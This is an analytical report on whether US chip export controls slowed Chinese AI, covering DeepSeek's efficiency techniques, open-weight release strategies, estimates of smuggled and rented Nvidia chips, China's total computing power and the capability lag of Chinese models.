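Later DeepSeek models mostly save memory and reduce the computation needed for long conversations. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced sparse attention, in which a small component scores all the earlier tokens and the model attends only to the highest-scoring ones. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), in a conversation of a million tokens V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's computation for each new token and 10 per cent of its memory for the record of earlier tokens, even though V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek also stores most of V4's weights as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory but not yet time, because today's chips are no faster at calculations that mix 4-bit numbers with other formats.

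In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that the model stores 890 bytes per token. A million-token conversation therefore takes up less than a gigabyte of fast memory, plus a fixed amount for the most recent tokens. At V3's rate, it would take 70 gigabytes. For companies short of high-bandwidth memory, this is probably the most valuable of DeepSeek's efficiency gains.

Other Chinese labs use similar designs. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), a Stanford study of four Chinese model families, describes Moonshot's Kimi K2 as having a trillion weights and using 32 billion of them for each token. The largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 235 billion weights and uses 22 billion per token.

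### Did the controls cause these gains?

The controls clearly caused the workarounds for slow links. Zhao and colleagues present them as responses to the H800's reduced link speed, which exists only because of export rules. They add that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

The case is weaker for the other methods, which have a longer history outside China. The French company Mistral had released a mixture-of-experts model before V3. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, says that the design is now standard in leading frontier models. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, although no open model as large as V3 had used it. Memory is also a constraint for labs that can buy any chip. Zhao and colleagues say that models'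 memory needs grow by more than 1,000 per cent a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50 per cent.

American labs also have good reason to pursue efficiency, because it lets them train larger models or serve more customers with the same chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, before V3 came out.

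V3's low training cost was also less unusual than it seemed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, slightly fewer than the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek therefore did very competent work within known limits. Scarcity probably made its engineers pursue these savings earlier and harder, but most of the ideas would have spread anyway.

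### Why efficiency does not close a gap in chips

Even if the controls had caused every one of these gains, China would not necessarily have caught up, because DeepSeek published its methods and American labs can use them. Suppose an American lab has ten times as many chips as a Chinese lab, and the Chinese lab finds a way to get twice as much out of each chip. Effective computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the work each one does:

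| | American lab | Chinese lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10 × 1 = 10 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 10 |
| Only the Chinese lab uses the method | 10 × 1 = 10 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 5 |
| Both labs use the method | 10 × 2 = 20 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 10 |

An efficiency gain gives the Chinese lab an advantage only until the American lab copies it. If Chinese methods doubled efficiency every year and the American lab copied each improvement after three months, the Chinese lab would stay 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as efficient. The tenfold gap would shrink to about 8.4.

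Greater efficiency helps the Chinese lab reach a fixed level of capability. If a model takes 1.5 units of computing power to train, a lab with one unit can't train it. If a new method doubles efficiency, the same model takes 0.75 units, and the lab can. Meanwhile, the American lab has moved on to a larger model. Efficiency gains can therefore spread a given capability sooner without changing the gap between the two labs.

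A tenfold gap is a realistic assumption. Luong cites estimates that four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, though another estimate for China is $98 billion. The gap between individual training runs can be wider. Luong puts xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations, about 33 times the 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

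Some of DeepSeek's methods even work better on the chips that China can't buy. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast a model like V3 could generate text if communication between chips were the only limit. The maximum is about 67 tokens a second over the network cards in DeepSeek's servers, and about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 system, which joins 72 chips with fast links. These are theoretical maximums, but they show that an American lab with such a system could gain more from DeepSeek's design than DeepSeek does. Only the workarounds for slow links narrow the gap, because they recover some of the performance lost to the controls and are of little use to labs with fast links.

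Changes in American policy can also outweigh years of engineering. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that recent rule changes cut the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted Nvidia chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. To gain as much from efficiency alone, Chinese labs would need to double their efficiency nearly three times without anyone else copying the improvements.

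DeepSeek says it is short of chips. When it previewed V4 in April 2026, it said the Pro version could cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity" (The Daily Star, *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*). V4-Pro uses less than four times as many weights per token as Flash, so much of the price difference probably reflects scarcity rather than the cost of computation. The South China Morning Post reports that DeepSeek expected trouble meeting demand until Huawei's Ascend 950 systems became available in the second half of the year.

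Saving on computation may also make models worse. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) notes that most of the main open-weight families adopted sparse attention in 2025 and 2026, and that open-weight models then began to fall further behind closed ones, to about six months behind. A model with sparse attention consults only selected tokens, so it can miss relevant ones. DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash could make such selection errors in untested conditions. But the timing alone is weak evidence that sparse attention widened the gap, because a shortage of chips, poorer training data or weaker methods in the last stages of training could also have done so.

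### What developers copied around US policy events

Jin and colleagues looked for a wider response among software developers. They used data from GitHub, a website where developers share code in folders called repositories. A "fork" is a copy that a user makes of someone else's repository to use or change it. They counted weekly forks per repository around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, the chip controls of 7 October 2022 and 17 October 2023, and the memory rule of 2 December 2024. They covered five weeks around each event and used the week just before it as the baseline.

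The researchers separated repositories related to large language models from all others, and divided the forks into a series they associate with China and one they associate with the United States. Around the events, language-model repositories gained about 143 more forks a week per thousand repositories in the Chinese series and 12 more in the American one. The two series diverged most around the events that directly restricted advanced chips. Jin and colleagues conclude that the pattern is consistent with Chinese developers turning to open models as access to American technology became less certain.

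Comparing against American forks in the same weeks helps account for worldwide surges of interest in AI. The researchers also compared language-model repositories with others, which helps account for general changes in how much Chinese developers use GitHub. The simpler figures of 0.143 and 0.012 leave out this second comparison.

The "China-associated" label refers to the time of day at which someone forked a repository, and the repository itself could come from any country. The study assigned forks made in hours 0 to 17 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the study did too, the Chinese series includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. The Chinese window is also three times as long as the American one, which could explain part of the difference in absolute numbers but would not by itself produce a rise twelve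 times as large.

The events themselves also make it hard to identify a cause:

- The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American chipmaking and did not cut off Chinese developers from anything.
- DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of the memory rule. Developers may have been copying repositories because of V3.
- If the study counted weeks back from the date of each event, the baseline for the October 2022 rule falls almost entirely in China's National Day holiday. Chinese activity would have risen the next week whatever Washington did.

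With only four events, one or two coincidences like these can substantially change the average. The study therefore shows that copying of language-model repositories increased around these dates, mostly at hours when Chinese developers are awake, but not that the controls caused the increase. Forks are also weak evidence about the labs' behavior, since developers who copy a repository have no part in deciding whether DeepSeek publishes its next model.

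The same paper counts papers on efficiency, such as those on compressing models or running them on phones. After the 2022 controls, the number from Chinese institutions grew relative to the number from American ones. Jin and colleagues read this as a shift in emphasis, but they measure the difference between the two counts, not efficiency papers as a share of all AI papers. China's total output of AI papers was also growing fast, so the difference could have widened even if efficiency papers remained the same share of that output.

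### Why Chinese labs publish their weights

A lab short of chips has several reasons to release its model's weights, including that other companies can then supply the large amount of computing power needed to serve millions of users. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business and seem to rely on customers and partners to host their models. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies in China were reportedly using their own installations of DeepSeek models. Efficient design makes self-hosting easier. Zhao and colleagues say that V3 can run on a server costing about $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens a second for a single user.

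Outsiders can also improve an open model at their own expense. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official releases from American and Chinese developers with 1,792 versions that others had adapted from them. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official model on standard tests, most clearly among small models. This is partly luck, because the best of many attempts tends to beat a single one, but the original developer can still study the best versions without paying for the failed ones. Chinese labs also build on one another's models, as DeepSeek did when it used a Qwen model as the base for a smaller version of R1.

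Luong argues that wide use also helps new companies attract staff, investors and customers, and that users' adaptations speed up the next round of improvement. Chinese open models have become popular abroad as well as at home, which adds to these benefits.

These advantages do not show that scarcity is the reason for open release. Meta published the weights of its Llama models although it had some of the largest chip clusters in the world, and many Chinese labs first built on those models. Alibaba, which runs China's leading cloud business and can afford a broad range of models, publishes its weights, and so do DeepSeek and Moonshot, which each concentrate on one flagship. If scarcity were the main motive, the companies with the most computing power should be the least open.

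Alibaba gives away Qwen models to sell the cloud services on which companies run them. Labs without a cloud business hope that a large base of users will lead to paid products, although Meinhardt and colleagues are unsure whether this will earn much. Giving models away may also cost less in China than elsewhere because, as Luong notes, Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software. Publicity is also valuable to a start-up that needs capital. According to Fortune (2026), MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, the company behind Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by April their shares had risen 370 and 700 per cent above the offer price.

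State policy has also favoured openness since before the chip controls. The government's 2017 plan for AI promoted open-source platforms, and the five-year plan of 2021 made open source part of national digital strategy. Some local governments now fund open-source AI directly. But DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before V3 made it famous, so policy can't explain the most influential release. The government mainly created favourable conditions, above all by training many engineers.

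Competition at home best explains the timing of the open releases. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025, five months after R1, the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Baidu had faced chip controls since 2022 and changed its approach only after a rival's free model had won over developers. Z.ai and Moonshot also became more open over time. By the time DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Fortune reports, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas had all published strong open models that year. A lab that charged for a closed model of similar quality would have struggled to find customers.

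Luong calls it an open question whether Chinese labs release their models openly by preference or necessity. The evidence suggests both, with scarcity mattering most for small labs such as DeepSeek, whose success then put pressure on other labs. The controls may therefore have encouraged open release indirectly, through one influential company. If so, relaxing them now would probably not reverse the trend, because a lab with more chips would still face rivals that give their models away.

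Beijing could reverse open release more easily. Meinhardt and colleagues do not expect an imminent change of policy, but they think a serious accident or security threat involving AI could lead the government to restrict open models quickly. Chinese officials are also increasingly worried about misuse. Restrictions would affect only new releases.

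## Smuggled chips and rented chips

Chinese companies also kept using chips that the United States had restricted. Some were smuggled into China. Others stayed in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Japan, and Chinese customers rented them over the internet. Nobody publishes a count of either, so estimates rely on court cases, news reports, customs records and a good deal of inference.

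### How controlled chips get into China

Smugglers usually buy chips in a country where the purchase is legal and then send them on. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two patterns. Shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers in a third country and re-export them. Front companies that set up as cloud providers buy large quantities directly from server makers and pass on some of the chips.

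The biggest case so far resembles the front-company pattern. American prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a company that could not have stored or used them all. Prosecutors allege that brokers sent most of the servers on to China, but they trace only $510 million worth there specifically. The charges are not yet proven.

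In another large case, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, though nobody has shown this. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China.

C4ADS also found smaller flows in public records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, which suppliers had bundled into larger contracts. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These amounts are tiny next to the Supermicro case, but C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

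Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips once they are in the country, so dealers advertise them openly. In 2024, reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found between 70 and 100 sellers. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it warns that sellers' figures are unreliable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

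### How Epoch AI estimated the total

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total at both points.

For the export end, it listed the cases of diverted or missing chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported for 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed alone account for nearly nine-tenths of this. Epoch AI then adjusted the list in both directions:

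smuggled chips = (chips in reported cases × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

The first adjustment lowers the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, while its range for Megaspeed starts at zero. It also discounts all the reports for general inaccuracy.

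Dividing by the detection rate raises the total again. Epoch AI uses a middle value of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though one of its notes puts the upper end at 60. It bases the middle value partly on estimated detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It expects investigators to catch a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments.

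If 130,000 of the reported H100e reached China, the true total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.3 million at 10 per cent, and about 160,000 at 80 per cent. The court records are not enough to determine the rate. Using a single rate is also crude, since a scheme worth billions is probably easier to detect than a suitcase of chips. If investigators have already found the largest schemes, the true total is lower than a 25 per cent rate implies.

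For the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, as CNAS had done. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that sellers handle about 82 per cent of the trade. Dividing by 0.82 gives 144,000 chips. A few very large sellers would push the real figure higher.

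Epoch AI put all these ranges into a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and records how often each total comes up. Epoch AI then averaged the results from the two ends, giving somewhat more weight to the diversion cases.

| Estimate through 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
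| From the resale market | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is close to the resale figure, despite the extra weight on diversion, because both distributions have a long tail of very high totals and averaging them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, so the combined low end of 290,000 is above both of the separate low ends. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. The methods share some evidence, since some of the chips that journalists saw on sale in China may have been Supermicro's, so the published range is probably too narrow.

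### Other estimates and the customs gap

CNAS had made a similar estimate, but only for 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, had also made one in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which added a simulation for 2025 to the CNAS figure.

| | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | about 140,000 | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS's figure | 216,000 | 452,000 |
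| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 660,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 46 per cent above ChinaTalk's, but it counts only about 23 per cent more chips. The rest of the difference is because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, such as the B200, which ChinaTalk rates at about 2.5 H100s.

Each estimate's median falls within the ranges of the other two. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for dealers largely from CNAS, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be. The estimates also depend heavily on which cases become public. News of the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

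Customs records can be used to check for smuggling without relying on reported cases. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments from Malaysia to China. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have good reason to mislabel shipments leaving Malaysia, but much less reason to mislabel them on arrival in China, where selling the chips is legal.

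At about $18,000 per H100e, the price implied by the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100e from one country alone, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's total of 660,000. The gap could have other causes, such as goods in transit that the two countries record differently, and some of the servers may have held no AI chips. It also probably overlaps with the reported cases, so it should not be added to Epoch AI's total. But it makes the lowest estimates, such as CNAS's low end of under 20,000 chips for 2024, harder to believe.

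### A large share of China's stock and a small share of the world's

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. An additional 660,000 H100e would be about 55% of that amount, but only about 3% of the world's total of about 20 million.

| Smuggled chips through 2025 | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
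| Increase over China's other 1.2 million | 24% | 55% | 133% |
| Share of all AI chips in China | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| Share of the world's stock | 1.5% | 3% | 8% |

In the median estimate, smuggling increased China's computing power by half, which is a serious failure of enforcement. But the smuggled total was only about equal to what the American developer xAI had at the time. Google alone owned about 5 million H100e, more than seven times the smuggled total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Smuggling on the scale reported so far can't close a gap of that size.

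The smuggled chips are also less useful than the same number in a single cluster, because training a frontier model requires thousands of chips in one place and many buyers hold only small lots. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, though reporters also heard of a single order for 2,000. Nvidia does not repair smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

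Smuggled chips matter more for training, because China's own chips are poorly suited to it. CNAS looked at 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built by 2025 and whose training hardware was known. Only two had used Chinese chips. A smuggled H100 can therefore do work that Huawei chips with similar computing power often can't.

### Why renting was legal

American law generally allowed Chinese companies to rent controlled chips abroad, because the chips did not move. Providers only had to turn away customers on sanctions lists and refuse certain uses, such as military ones.

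Rental also gave Chinese companies better chips than they could buy. Washington barred sales of Blackwell chips to China, and its licences for the H200 reportedly limited each customer to 75,000. Rental had no such limit and included Blackwells, notes King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

The known rental deals are large. In December 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. At 2.5 H100e each, that is about 37,500 H100e. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest language models in data centres in South-East Asia. Many Chinese customers there have signed contracts for five to seven years.

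Chinese companies can train models on chips abroad and bring the models home without the chips. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models back to China.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. CNAS (2026) notes that the US government does not require them to verify who their customers are or to share that information with it. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say.

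King therefore estimated upper and lower limits on how much computing power Chinese companies rent. She started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Excluding chips sold to China and to companies that do not rent them out leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI developers use leaves about 11 million, and further deductions among smaller buyers leave about 9 million. This is her upper limit, which Chinese companies could reach only if nobody else rented any chips. Her lower limit, based on reported deals, is 670,000 H100e, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to that.

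ChinaTalk estimated rented capacity at about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up likely capacity at known sites, then applied a multiplier for unreported deals. The largest known site is a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance. If King and ChinaTalk are roughly right, Chinese companies gained at least as much computing power from renting as from smuggling, and they rented mostly in the open.

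Chinese developers can probably do large training runs on chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for this, because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre. Delay is a serious problem when one run is split between distant sites, but a developer can do the whole run in Johor. Reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models abroad also suggest that this is practical. China's limits on sending its users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than delay.

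### Attempts to close the gap

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the bill would let the government extend export controls to the remote use of American technology if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

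BIS acted first, issuing the remote-access rule in November 2026 under its existing powers. Tencent's deal in Japan is nearly fifty times the rule's threshold of about 760 H200s.

A provider could try to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among many sites. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network, so the sites would have to operate separately. At 760 chips per site, Chinese companies would need nearly 900 sites to keep the 670,000 H100e that King estimates they rent, and each site would have too few chips to train a frontier model. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for other customers and later switched to Chinese customers.

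The BIS rule has weaknesses too. A seller needs a licence only if it knows how the data centre will use the chips, and BIS did not create a general duty for cloud companies to identify their customers. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see next. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rental deals could be challenged. Existing providers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule's effect on chip rental is not yet known.

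### China's total computing power

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. Most of the difference comes from what they include. Adding each source in turn, with ChinaTalk's figures for everything except smuggling and Epoch AI's median for that, gives the following picture for the end of 2025:

| Source | H100e added | Running total | Share of world's 20 million |
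|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2% |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese chips | 200,000 | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 2.02 million | 10% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 3.05 million | 15% |

Epoch AI's survey of chip owners puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent. It counts only Huawei's chips and legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD, so it corresponds to the second row. Epoch AI's later analysis of customs records finds that about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China. That roughly matches the fourth row, probably because Chinese customs officials record many smuggled servers as ordinary imports. The match is only approximate because the customs analysis runs into 2026.

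ChinaTalk's own total is 2.8 million H100e, or 14 per cent, because it uses the lower smuggling figure of 452,000. Its range is 1.8 to 4.8 million. In a companion article, Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk estimated the total from the computing power Chinese developers would need to train their models and serve their users. He also got about 2.8 million, without having seen the other result. He calls his method the less precise of the two and says both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

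An official Chinese figure gives some further support. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop on 16-bit numbers, so if the figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. That would fall between the third and fourth rows, as expected if officials missed some of the smuggled chips and left out rented ones. If the figure counts 8-bit operations, it would equal only half as many H100e.

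These totals measure arithmetic, which favours Huawei's chips and understates some others. Nvidia's H20 counts for only 0.15 of an H100, but it has so much fast memory that ChinaTalk thinks it may be better than an H100 at running finished models. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s. ChinaTalk also does not subtract chips that have worn out.

The exact total is uncertain, but American-designed chips that Chinese companies smuggled or rented make up more than half of the total in the table. The controls have limited what China can legally own far more than what it can use. China's use is still modest by American standards. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry.

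### What made leakage rise and fall

The black market changed most clearly after Washington suddenly banned unlicensed H20 sales in April 2025. The *Financial Times* found that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips in China over the next three months. One seller handled about $400 million. Black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the restriction in July.

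Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 44,000 H100e. The H20 had supplied about 220,000 H100e in little more than a year, or around 50,000 a quarter. The reported smuggling during the ban was therefore nearly as large as the legal supply that the ban cut off. Dealers were already smuggling chips before April, and many buyers wanted B200s, which the US government had never let them buy, so not all of the smuggling was a response to the ban. But the timing suggests that some customers who lose a legal supplier turn to an illegal one within weeks.

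Washington has also given buyers time to stock up by announcing rules before they take effect. In March 2025, two months before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, 366 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of those systems were for genuine data centres, so the figure does not measure smuggling. Samsung similarly rushed memory to China before the 2024 rule.

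Profit also draws people into smuggling. Epoch AI says smuggled chips could sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, so a smuggler could lose some shipments and still make a good profit. CNAS estimates that the smugglers in just three reported cases made about $140 million, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

Rental prices suggest that the premium did not reach customers who rented chips. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent inside China than in the United States, which would be strange if smuggled and stockpiled chips had been very scarce. H200 server prices in mainland China later tripled, possibly because smuggling had become harder, but demand for AI computing had also grown everywhere.

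Enforcement grew tougher after 2024. Singapore charged three men in a case involving servers worth $390 million. Fortune (2025) reports that the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that the Malaysian government set up a task force. The Supermicro and Megaspeed investigations followed. Epoch AI thinks that breaking up these large operations may have reduced the flow of smuggled chips, though it has no estimate for 2026. Such cases take time. BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the suspected front company long before prosecutors announced charges.

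CNAS proposes rewards for people who report smuggling and software that would let a chip's owner prove the chip is not in China. Either would help measure the detection rate, the most uncertain number in Epoch AI's estimate. Tracking chips would also show whether a seized shipment was one of many or made up most of the smuggling.

Smuggled computing power can also rise without an increase in the number of chips smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 66 per cent more chips in 2025 than in 2024, but three times as many H100e, because the newer chips were much more powerful. Buyers in the rest of the world also get more powerful chips. The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so smuggled computing power has to grow at that rate to keep its share. Between July and September 2026, Google's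 chip supplier Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e, three times the median estimate for everything smuggled into China through 2025.

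## Did the chip controls slow China, and what carries over to models

Chinese companies ended up with far less computing power than their American rivals, but much more than the US government intended. Analysts still disagree about whether the controls slowed Chinese AI, partly because they measure different things.

### What each side measures

McGuire, who defends the controls, judges them by total computing power. He argues that chips are America's one advantage because China matches or beats the United States in everything else AI needs, including data, research talent, algorithms and electricity. By his measure, the controls have worked. Huawei makes a few per cent of Nvidia's output, and McGuire estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than its factories could make in any year until 2028 or 2029. He also found no large cluster of AI chips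 outside China that a Chinese company both owned and ran.

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, which is awkward for this view. McGuire responded in an interview, Froman's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), that China was using every available route to stay six to eight months behind and was relying more on American technology to do it. According to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it had taken from American labs. McGuire may be right, but his view is hard to disprove, because weak Chinese models can be taken as evidence that the controls are working and strong ones as evidence that they are leaking.

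Chris Miller concluded in his AI Frontiers article that the controls on tools had greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking. On whether the hardware limits had held back Chinese models, he answered "not really" in July 2025. He thought the shortage might matter more for running models than for training them, since DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1. But he also noted reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips were idle, many of them in data centres that state-owned firms ran badly. He found only one announced deal for Huawei's AI chips abroad, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it.

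RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that this would matter less than people feared, because a country with an equally good model and a tenth of the computing power can run only a tenth as many copies. Chinese models did not catch up that year by Epoch AI's measure, described below, but the argument about copies does not depend on the forecast.

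Other critics look at market share, software and self-sufficiency. Castro argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), published by Tech Policy Press, that every customer who has to leave Nvidia helps fund a Chinese rival, and that every developer who learns Huawei's software is one fewer using Nvidia's. He accepts that the controls delayed projects and made Chinese firms use worse technology, but thinks the delay isn't worth facing a stronger competitor later. According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market rose from below 10 per cent in 2020 to 41 per cent in 2025. Part of that rise only reflects Nvidia's absence.

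FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) replies that Xi Jinping's policy of technological self-reliance began before the chip controls. That is true, but the controls still brought Chinese chipmakers extra customers.

These positions are more compatible than they sound. McGuire is describing computing power in the next few years, Miller described models up to mid-2025, and Castro is worried about who will lead the chip industry in the long run. Their disagreement is about timing. A large temporary shortage is worth a stronger Huawei later if the next few years of AI development matter most, but it may not be if AI spreads slowly through the economy.

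### How far behind Chinese models are

A capability lag is the number of months between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a follower matching it. Epoch AI estimates it, and so does the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. Both use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. They treat each model as a pupil and each task as an exam question, then find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. In CAISI's version:

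chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Because all the tasks are rated on one difficulty scale, analysts can compare models that were not tested on exactly the same tasks.

American developers have built every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

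After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated its lag in several ways:

| Follower | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI's index | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | 8 |
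| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's choice of tests | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis's index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |

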